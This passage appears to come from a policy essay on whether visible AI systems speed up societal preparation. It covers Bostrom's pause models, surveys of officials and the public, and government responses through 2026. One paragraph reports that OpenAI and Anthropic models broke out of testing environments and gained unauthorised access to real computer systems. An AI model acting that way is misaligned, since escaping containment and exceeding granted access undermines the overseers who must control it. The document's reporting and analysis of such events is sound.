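If the initial risk is again 20% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 72 years when *r* is 0.02 and about 18 years when it is 0.2. Slow preparation now makes the best wait longer, because the risk takes more time to fall and each year of waiting adds little background risk. The best wait raises the overall chance of survival from 80% to about 89% in the slow case and to 98% in the fast one. Even so, the first year of waiting adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival when preparation is slow, compared with 3.5 when it is fast.

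This reversal requires a low risk of extinction from other dangers. If that risk were 1% a year, slow preparation would again favour launching at once, and fast preparation would favour waiting about seven years. Two people who agree about how slowly societies prepare can therefore still disagree about whether to hurry, because one of them counts future generations or worries less about engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

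Both versions treat *r* as fixed. Defenders of iterative deployment think it isn't, and that people can move from the slow rate to the fast one by making systems visible. If they are right, doing so would be much better than waiting 72 years.

### What changes once the system exists

Bostrom makes a similar argument about technical safety. Before AGI is available, a period he calls Phase 1, researchers have to work with precursor systems and theories without knowing which design will matter. In Phase 2 they have the actual system, so they can run it in constrained conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

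The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with these phases has the following rates, all of them assumptions:

| Period | Length | Share of remaining risk removed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI is available | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d | indefinite | 2% |

On these numbers, researchers remove about 48% of the risk in their first 1.3 years with the real system. In Phase 1, the same reduction would take almost 13 years at 5% a year, or a little over six at 10%. The best pause is often close to 1.3 years, because after that the risk falls much more slowly while people keep dying.

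If decision-makers can also shorten Phase 1, skipping it is often optimal in the model. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, the initial risk is 50% and Phase 1 work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The best plan in the model is to get the capability at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26%. Keeping the ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years would lower the risk to about 16%, but on Bostrom's assumptions the deaths during the longer wait would outweigh that benefit. Someone using the long-run survival model would probably choose to keep the ten years.

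People can also learn how dangerous the system is once they have it. In another version of the model, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. The best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, which isn't possible with a launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

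The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, found a weaker case for waiting until late. Gan modeled the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The model's main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan inserted a 12-month pause for safety research at different points.

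A pause at the start cut the probability of catastrophe to 15%, and no later start did better. Knowledge gained early protects every later step, while a late pause leaves people exposed to a powerful model the whole time. Making research three times as productive by the end of the period did not change the best date. If half of the early knowledge became useless as capabilities rose, the best date moved by two months, with a negligible gain. A late pause was clearly better only when Gan combined the two assumptions. Starting about nine months in was then best, leaving a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

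The two papers differ partly because Bostrom assumes a much larger jump in productivity. His researchers reduce risk 11 to 23 times as fast in Phase 2a as in Phase 1, measured as continuous rates, while Gan assumes a tripling. Bostrom's main model also leaves the death rate unchanged during the pause, although he thinks near-AGI systems are more likely to make the world more dangerous than safer. When he doubled the death rate, the best pauses became only modestly shorter. The case for hurrying through Phase 1 depends on a guess about how much faster safety research becomes once the real system is available, which nobody has measured.

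Even if Bostrom is right about researchers, the rest of society would not automatically share the gain. Society would prepare faster only if officials, hospitals and network operators could see what the system does, for instance through demonstrations.

### Does early work speed up later work?

A year of preparation that removes little risk itself can still be valuable if it makes later years more productive. Suppose a society has ten years before a dangerous system arrives. The societal part of the risk, meaning the part that better preparation could remove, falls at a rate of 0.02 a year before advanced systems are visible and 0.20 a year afterward. Nine years without visible systems followed by one year with them would leave 68% of this risk, while five years of each would leave 33%.

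Here the effects of the two kinds of year add together, and a year with visible systems is worth ten years of advance preparation, meaning work done before the systems or their close precursors can be seen. But suppose each early year also trains some of the people who will respond later, and so raises the rate at which visible years reduce risk by 0.02. After five early years, that rate is 0.30 instead of 0.20. The table shows the share of societal risk left at the end under both assumptions. All numbers are illustrative.

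| Years without visible systems | Years with them | Risk left if the years simply add up | Risk left if early years also speed up later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 68% | 57% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0 | 5 | 37% | 37% |
| 0 | 7 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 10 | 14% | 14% |

With five early years and five visible years, one more early year now reduces the exponent by 0.12, made up of 0.02 directly and 0.02 in each of the five visible years that follow. One more visible year reduces it by 0.30, so a visible year is worth 2.5 years of advance preparation, down from ten.

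At the end of the fifth year, the society has reduced its risk by only about 10%, the same as it would have without any multiplying effect. Someone who measured readiness then would conclude that the early years had been nearly useless. The multiplying effect appears only once systems are visible, when the society responds to them 50% faster than it otherwise would. The strong form of the premise can therefore seem true in every year before the systems appear, even if it is false.

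Because early years help by multiplying later work, they add little when there is little later work. With nine early years and one visible year, an extra early year reduces the exponent by only 0.04, compared with 0.38 for an extra visible year, so the ratio is almost back to ten. A short visible period is one of the dangers of waiting to see, and a society that expects one would need early work that reduces risk directly, such as buying backup generators for hospitals.

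The multiplying effect is not a reason to keep systems hidden either. If the dangerous system will arrive in ten years regardless, having precursors visible for all ten leaves 14% of the risk, which is better than any other split in the table. The effect matters when an early start also brings the dangerous system closer. Suppose an early start gives up the five years of advance preparation but slows the later transition, so that society gets seven visible years instead of five. Many at OpenAI favoured this kind of exchange in 2023. It leaves 25% of the risk, compared with 33% without the exchange if the years simply add up, or 20% if the early years would have sped up preparation in the later ones. The exchange is therefore good in the first case and bad in the second. To make up for the five lost years, society needs only six more months of visible time in the first case, but three more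 years in the second.

Early work can plausibly have this effect. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suggested that research on one specific danger done decades in advance might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. The researcher might choose the wrong danger or approach, or do work that better tools would later make easy. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, and the motor-car commission's worry about dust is an example.

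By contrast, Ord thought that work that expands or redirects later efforts is worth more when done early. An early hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, and early work of this kind could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Skills, money and political influence keep their value even if the danger takes an unexpected form. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though Ord was least sure about this consideration. These are rough judgments about people trying to reduce existential risk, and a government department may not grow in the same way. But they suggest that the value of an early year depends heavily on how people use it. Ten years spent drafting detailed rules for an imagined product might add little, while ten years spent training evaluators and giving an agency the power to demand information could make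 the later response much faster.

The effect can also fade. Trained staff leave, budgets shrink when attention moves elsewhere, and methods designed for one generation of AI may not work on the next. If half of the boost has disappeared by the time systems become visible, the five-and-five case leaves 26% of the risk instead of 20%, about the same as the early start with seven visible years.

So the disagreement about the value of early years is mainly about whether early preparation multiplies the effect of later work, and by how much. Slow progress before systems are visible cannot settle it. It would help to compare places that had trained people, drafted measures or built institutions before the systems appeared with places that had not, and see which responded better.

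### Who would be able to pause?

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice fails if nobody can slow down at the end. In the example where the initial risk is 50% and AGI would normally take ten years, reaching AGI at once and then pausing for 1.3 years leads to a launch risk of 26%. If the pause never happens, the risk is 50%. Taking the full ten years and then launching without a pause would carry a risk of about 30%. Hurrying therefore looks good only to someone fairly confident that the pause will happen.

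The easiest pause to arrange is for the leading developer to stop until a rival catches up, which needs no new law or enforcement agency. But Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project thinks the country in front is between four and eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A year would cover all of Phase 2a, which lasts less than four months, and about two thirds of Phase 2b. A company whose nearest competitor is in the same country may have far less time.

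A government could impose a longer pause, though Bostrom worries that it might exempt military projects or never lift the ban. States could also agree on one. The tools needed to slow AI development probably did not exist as of July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build them in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

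The AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan depends on the United States and China cooperating on a temporary pause in frontier research, as Semafor reported. Such an agreement might be in both countries' interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends on how far ahead or behind the country is. When the risk is above the thresholds of both the leader and the follower, both choose safety. The model assumes that governments know how large the risk is, but they may not know until they have seen something that frightens them.

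Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and two of them directly concern readiness. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If a compute overhang builds up during a ban, progress may be explosive once the ban ends, before the world has had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. He also thinks a failed campaign for a pause could do some good by leading people to prepare more seriously.

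A working pause needs people who can tell whether a data centre is idle, officials with the power to stop a training run, and governments that have already discussed the terms. Much of this takes years to set up, and most of it can be done before anyone has seen the final system. If societies would build the ability to pause during Phase 1, cutting that phase short makes the pause at the end less likely. Bostrom's model leaves out this effect because it assumes decision-makers can simply choose how long to pause.

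## Did ChatGPT change what the public and officials thought?

In spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the non-profit CivicPulse asked 524 elected local officials in the United States for their views on AI. A year later it put the same questions to another 504. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets of answers. The officials serve counties, municipalities and townships, so they do not vote on national law, but local rules can influence higher levels of government, as Seattle's AI guidelines influenced state law in Washington.

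### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

| Share of officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| agree that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| expect AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

In 2022 the officials split almost evenly on whether AI would be good for the country in the long run. A year later the pessimists outnumbered the optimists by more than two to one.

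The share who did not favour regulation fell by 44% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats. That is not a large difference, and the paper's test for a difference between the parties was not statistically significant. Republicans seem to have moved much further because more Democrats already favoured regulation.

More specific views changed much less. CivicPulse asked officials how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, mental health, misinformation and other things between 2025 and 2050, and whether each of fifteen policies would benefit the country. None of these answers changed significantly in the main analysis, which counted every "don't know" as neutral. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated what the officials who said "don't know" would have answered, expectations worsened significantly for jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Support for the policies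 still did not change significantly. Officials had become more enthusiastic about "regulation" in general, but not detectably more supportive of any specific policy, including regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the policies, so the survey could have missed a modest shift.

The survey also asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI now. In both years combined, 30% said they would and slightly more than half said they would not. Hatz and colleagues chart the answers by year but do not test for a change. They conclude that greater national attention to AI had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared. Most officials (57%) also thought their own government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

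The survey gives little sign that officials became better able to govern AI as their wish to see it governed grew. Feeling informed is a poor measure of competence, though, since someone who learns more about AI may become less sure of their own judgement. A council member who wants AI regulated but cannot judge a proposal adds to a society's political will to prepare but does little for its capacity to govern.

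### What the comparison can prove

Chance alone would not produce changes this large. With about 500 people in each survey, the 18-point rise in support for regulation has a margin of error of roughly six points. The mix of parties doesn't explain the rise either, because the share of Republicans rose from 55% in the first sample to 59% in the second, which should have lowered support.

It is much harder to show that ChatGPT was the cause. The image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion also opened to the public between the two surveys, as did GPT-4 and chatbots from Microsoft and Google. There was no control group, because no similar officials lived through the same year without hearing about any of these releases. The questionnaire partly makes up for this by including other policies. Support for stronger antitrust law, a stronger social safety net and a universal basic income did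 not change significantly, so officials had probably not just become more supportive of government intervention in general.

The series also had no earlier survey, so the two results fit a steady climb that began years before just as well as a sudden jump in November 2022. Because CivicPulse drew a new sample each time, nobody can tell which officials changed their minds, or whether the people willing to answer a survey about AI in 2023 differed from those willing to in 2022.

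Even if ChatGPT caused the whole rise, the survey is evidence only about *v*, the readiness gained in a year with visible systems. Estimating *u* would require data on how opinion changed before 2022, which the survey doesn't have.

A survey experiment can test cause and effect by choosing at random who sees a piece of information. Hatz and colleagues ran one inside their survey. Before judging AI's effect until 2100, a random group of officials read a prompt asking them to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale than those of officials who hadn't read the prompt, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the prompt only encouraged officials to think further ahead and gave them no new information about AI. A direct test of the premise would show some officials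 a working system, such as an agent that breaks into a computer network, give others a written forecast of the same capability, and compare both groups with officials who saw neither.

### Public opinion since 2016

Surveys of the public can fill in a few of the missing years. Most polls about AI cover a single moment, and Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable series are rare. One British series began six years before ChatGPT.

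In 2016 the polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% chose robots or AI. The share was 7% in February 2022. By mid-2023 it had reached 17%, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), and AI was the only cause on the list to have gained. Nuclear war still led with 55%. Prominent people had been giving warnings about AI throughout the years when few Britons chose it. Stephen Hawking, for example, said in 2014 that AI could end the human race.

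Another question in the same series showed a different pattern. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted their government to draw up realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than the year before and 37 more than in 2016. Support must therefore have been about 27% in 2016 and 44% in 2022, before ChatGPT. Nearly half of the rise came in that period, when there was little for the public to see, but support grew much faster afterwards, by 20 points in about a year compared with roughly three points a year before.

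The weak form of the premise predicts this, and it counts against the strong form, at least for the public's willingness to let a government prepare. But willingness is a small part of readiness, and some of the 2023 jump may be due to a public warning about AI. YouGov asked the question soon after the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement by leading researchers that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The prime minister had already responded to the statement in public.

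Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people in the United States whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the share who said it does, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
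| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. The launch had hardly changed the figure by then. The figure jumped in the following months, as millions of people tried the chatbot, competitors appeared and politicians began to talk about it.

After that, the overall share stayed within two points for three years, although AI systems became far more capable. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups were looking at the same technology, so its capabilities alone can't explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions.

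In other polls, concern fell and then began to rise again. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI would end the human race. That share was 43% in a smaller YouGov (2023) survey in November and 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov reported that it had begun to rise again by a later poll in 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

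These lines seem to show a single rise in concern in early 2023, followed by ups and downs that don't track capability. If people became more worried each time they saw a stronger system, the lines would have kept climbing. Concern probably isn't being held down by people not knowing that AI exists, since 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about it in June 2025, according to a Pew survey summarised by jc-aiwiki. But many people could have heard of AI without understanding what it can do.

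### Changed minds or new voices?

A society's view of a technology can become more critical even if nobody changes their mind. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found this in 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries during the first two months after its release. They classified each tweet by its stance towards the chatbot and inferred users' occupations and countries.

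People in jobs that depend on programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and view ChatGPT positively, while people whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The overall tone grew more critical mainly because these newcomers joined; the early users largely kept their views. National culture also mattered, though not always as the researchers had expected. Users from more individualistic countries joined earlier but were more negative. In countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty, fewer tweets were positive, but users joined no later than elsewhere.

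The study covers one platform, whose users are far from typical, and it stops in February 2023. But its main finding suggests that a visible system could affect policy without persuading anyone. When writers or teachers see that a chatbot can do part of their job, they have a reason to join a debate that was once left to engineers, and politicians start to hear from them.

Public access alone was not enough to draw those people into the discussion. OpenAI had already opened its image generator, DALL·E, to the public, and it attracted much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT attracted more because more jobs involve text than images, machine-written text is harder to recognise than machine-made pictures, and a partnership with Microsoft put the chatbot's functions into software people already used. On this account, many people notice a capability only once it affects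 their own work.

Polls that separate AI users from non-users give a mixed picture of how using AI affects people's views. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in March 2026, 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults, according to YouGov (2026). Using AI may make extreme outcomes more believable and everyday ones less alarming, but it is just as possible that the people who chose to try AI early were already more interested in the extreme outcomes.

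Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help to settle this, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a panel that could be used to do it. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) records that 1,241 of the 1,330 people interviewed in February and March 2026 took part again that summer. The panel can show how people react to future surprises in AI, but it can't show how they reacted to ChatGPT's release, because they had already been living with chatbots for more than three years by the time of these interviews.

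### Worried, but about something else first

People can worry about AI without considering it a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

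Only about 2% of voters held both views, which is fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction and about a third of those who gave AI priority. So most voters who gave AI priority in early summer 2026 were concerned about something other than human extinction.

It is probably unfair to say that these voters don't care, as the title of the piece does. A person can think a disaster is likely at some unknown date but still vote on the price of food because they see nothing a candidate could do about the disaster. Voters had also not become more confident that regulation would work. In Fox News polls, the share who trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

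### A warning without a product

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

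Coxon's posts drew attention, unlike most warnings before 2022, even though he had not released or demonstrated anything. This is evidence against the idea that people pay attention only to what they can see.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. It is hard to say how much of this concern was new, because 71% had already told YouGov (2026) in May, four months before the resignation, that AI was developing too fast. The best evidence of Coxon's effect is the size of his audience, which measures attention rather than how many people he convinced.

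The episode also does not show the effect of a warning alone, because Coxon's readers had recent news that fitted his claims. That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon appealed to such evidence himself, writing that everyone had witnessed the progress in hacking and other fields. He also had an insider's credibility, and had given up a job at a leading company to give the warning.

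Together with the flat British figures from 2016 to 2022, this suggests that more people listen to a forecast once they have seen something that makes it believable. One resignation cannot prove that, but if it is true, societies can take in a warning about a dangerous capability before they see the capability itself. A precursor system may be enough to make the warning believable, even if most people know of that system only from the news.

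The attention did not bring people of different political views together. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar gap that opened after 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. More recently the figures were 61% and 44%. Support for regulation had grown among local officials of both parties between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but by 2026 there was less reason to expect the next striking system to produce the same agreement.

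### What voters heard about in the midterms

Eight weeks after Coxon's posts, Americans elected a new Congress. The main AI issues in candidates' campaigns were job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, not loss of control over superintelligence.

Two of these harms were easy to see, because households get an electricity bill every month and parents can watch their children talk to chatbots. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named the risk of blackouts and 21% named job losses. But people can't learn what AI can do from electricity prices, which would rise just as much if the data centres were running a useless program. Visible AI can therefore draw attention to the side effects of building it while most people still have little idea of its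 capabilities.

This kind of attention prepares a society for some dangers but not others. A legislator who did everything those voters asked for might cap household power prices, set age limits for chatbots and pay for retraining. None of that would stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. Even when Americans thought about catastrophic harm, they were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity, the Quinnipiac University Poll found in September.

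Fear of job losses fits the premise less well, because most of it was about the future. In June 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Yet in late 2024, 72% of respondents in the survey that MarketingProfs reported were not worried about losing their own job or working hours to advances in AI. McClain and Park also note that job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans were concerned about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

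So a harm can become a campaign issue while it is still mostly a forecast. Unemployment probably had an advantage over extinction because people know what a layoff looks like, have seen earlier machines cause layoffs, and can name things a government might do about them. Advocates of preparing for an unseen danger may get further by describing it concretely, pointing to precedents, and proposing government responses than by waiting for the system that causes it.

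## What did governments do after ChatGPT, and how much of it lasted?

Public worry about AI does little to prepare society until governments turn it into rules, staff and money. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, China had issued rules for generative AI, Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and US President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI.

Accounts of this response often mix things of very different value. Hearings and debates show that officials are paying attention, while summit declarations, strategies and company pledges are announcements. A government can produce plenty of both without binding any company or hiring any evaluators, so it may pay close attention to AI while having little law in force and even less governance capacity.

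### Bills and laws in the United States

Members of Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to Hatz and colleagues. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, 440% more than the year before. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI from the Stanford University institute HAI, counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023, and still 102 in 2025.

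Most of the bills did not become law. The table shows how many did in the states. The 2023 figures come from Hatz and colleagues, and those for later years come from *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the tracking service MultiState.ai.

| Year | State AI bills introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

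Part of the jump after 2023 may come from the change of source, since trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report*, which summarises an earlier edition of the Stanford data, gives 49 state laws for 2023 and 131 for 2024, when about one in five of 629 bills became law. But definitions alone can't explain the growth, because Stanford HAI found fewer than ten state AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025.

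Congress has enacted much less. Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI laws in the ten years to 2025, though that is still the highest total in the G20. One is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Based on the research on focusing events, one would expect an early law of this kind.

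US federal agencies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, and 58 in 2025, according to the following year's edition. Policy changed direction in 2025 even though the total barely moved. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 measures that year, as the new president, Donald Trump, removed his predecessor's restrictions. The 2025 count also includes an export rule for advanced chips and model weights that the Trump administration rescinded in May.

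State legislatures have kept passing AI laws despite federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, though ten legislatures were still in session.

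The subjects of state laws changed too. Trump's order had exempted child safety and data centres, and states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, which users talk to as friends or partners, and 28 on data centres. Meanwhile, Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad laws against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado's legislators, who had passed the leading example in 2024, first postponed it and then narrowed its scope.

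Only a few of the 150 state laws deal with the most advanced models, so the total is a poor measure of readiness for dangerous AI. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers large developers above a revenue threshold. They must publish a framework for managing their models' risks, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). New York passed a similar law the same year. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that adds yearly audits by outside firms.

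### Beijing, London and Washington in 2023

China's government was the first of the three to impose binding rules on companies. Under its interim measures of July 2023, providers of generative AI are liable for what their systems produce. They must assess their own models against detailed standards. If a system generates illegal content, they must notify the authorities, suspend the system, and retrain or otherwise modify it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) explains that the main aim was to stop content that breaks the country's censorship rules.

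Officials had relaxed the draft considerably by then. They dropped a demand that providers guarantee the truth of their training data and outputs, and they limited the rules to services open to the public in mainland China, which exempted research and systems that hospitals, factories or government offices use internally. China had law in force less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, but it mostly dealt with forbidden speech. The rules would not have covered a model that could help someone attack a power grid, as long as its developer kept it off the public internet.

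The British government took longer to settle on a position. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the changes. In March 2023, when ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users, ministers wrote in a white paper that it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots. They also announced £100 million for a taskforce originally meant to help Britain develop and adopt these models.

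Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and they suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. In June he announced one. He also turned the taskforce towards safety, under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build AGI. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI.

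The declaration was not binding, but the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but he found that the institute began large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it a model. However, companies gave this access voluntarily, and Bernardi and colleagues had found that they did not give it before some earlier releases.

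Britain's laws on AI lagged behind its expertise. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that his government would not "rush to regulate" and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. By February 2024, ministers expected every country to eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems. The Labour Party promised such rules in its manifesto, won the election that July and repeated the promise when it set out its legislative plans. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had not yet kept this promise.

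Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. It required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also told agencies to work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, labelling AI-generated content and protecting workers and civil rights. A new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department would test models. The order gave the government information and the start of a technical staff much faster than Congress could have, but the next president could cancel it without legislation.

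### What happened to the American testing centre

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The institute survived the change of president but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The second renaming followed an executive order that replaced the official term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in this usage means AI in general, including systems far less capable than people.

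The centre's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads the parent agency, became acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress began to ask why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent director in November and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

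The centre could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although most of the leading developers are American. Karen Kornbluh (2026), who campaigns for stronger AI regulation, compares the centre's budget in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Drug regulators have thousands of products and factories to check, so the two budgets need not match. The British budget is a fairer comparison because the two institutes do similar work on many of the same models.

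Legislators know about the shortfall. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

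The centre is still operating. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI worked in partnership with the centre to publish DualChem, a benchmark for judging how risky AI models are in chemistry, in October 2026. The centre's history is close to what Downs expected of institutions that governments create during a burst of public alarm. It outlasted the administration that created it and kept some of its expertise, but it has too little money for its task. However, Downs blamed this sort of decline on fading public interest, whereas interest in AI was rising in 2026.

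### Europe's two timetables

The EU was already drafting its AI Act before ChatGPT, focusing on how people use AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems. Negotiators later agreed on stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which they initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Only a handful of models passed that threshold at the time. Legislators approved the Act in March 2024 and it came into force that August, but its duties were to begin in stages over several years.

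The first stage, in February 2025, banned certain uses, such as some forms of predictive policing. That July the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies follow the rules for general-purpose models. The rules began to apply on 2 August, and required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

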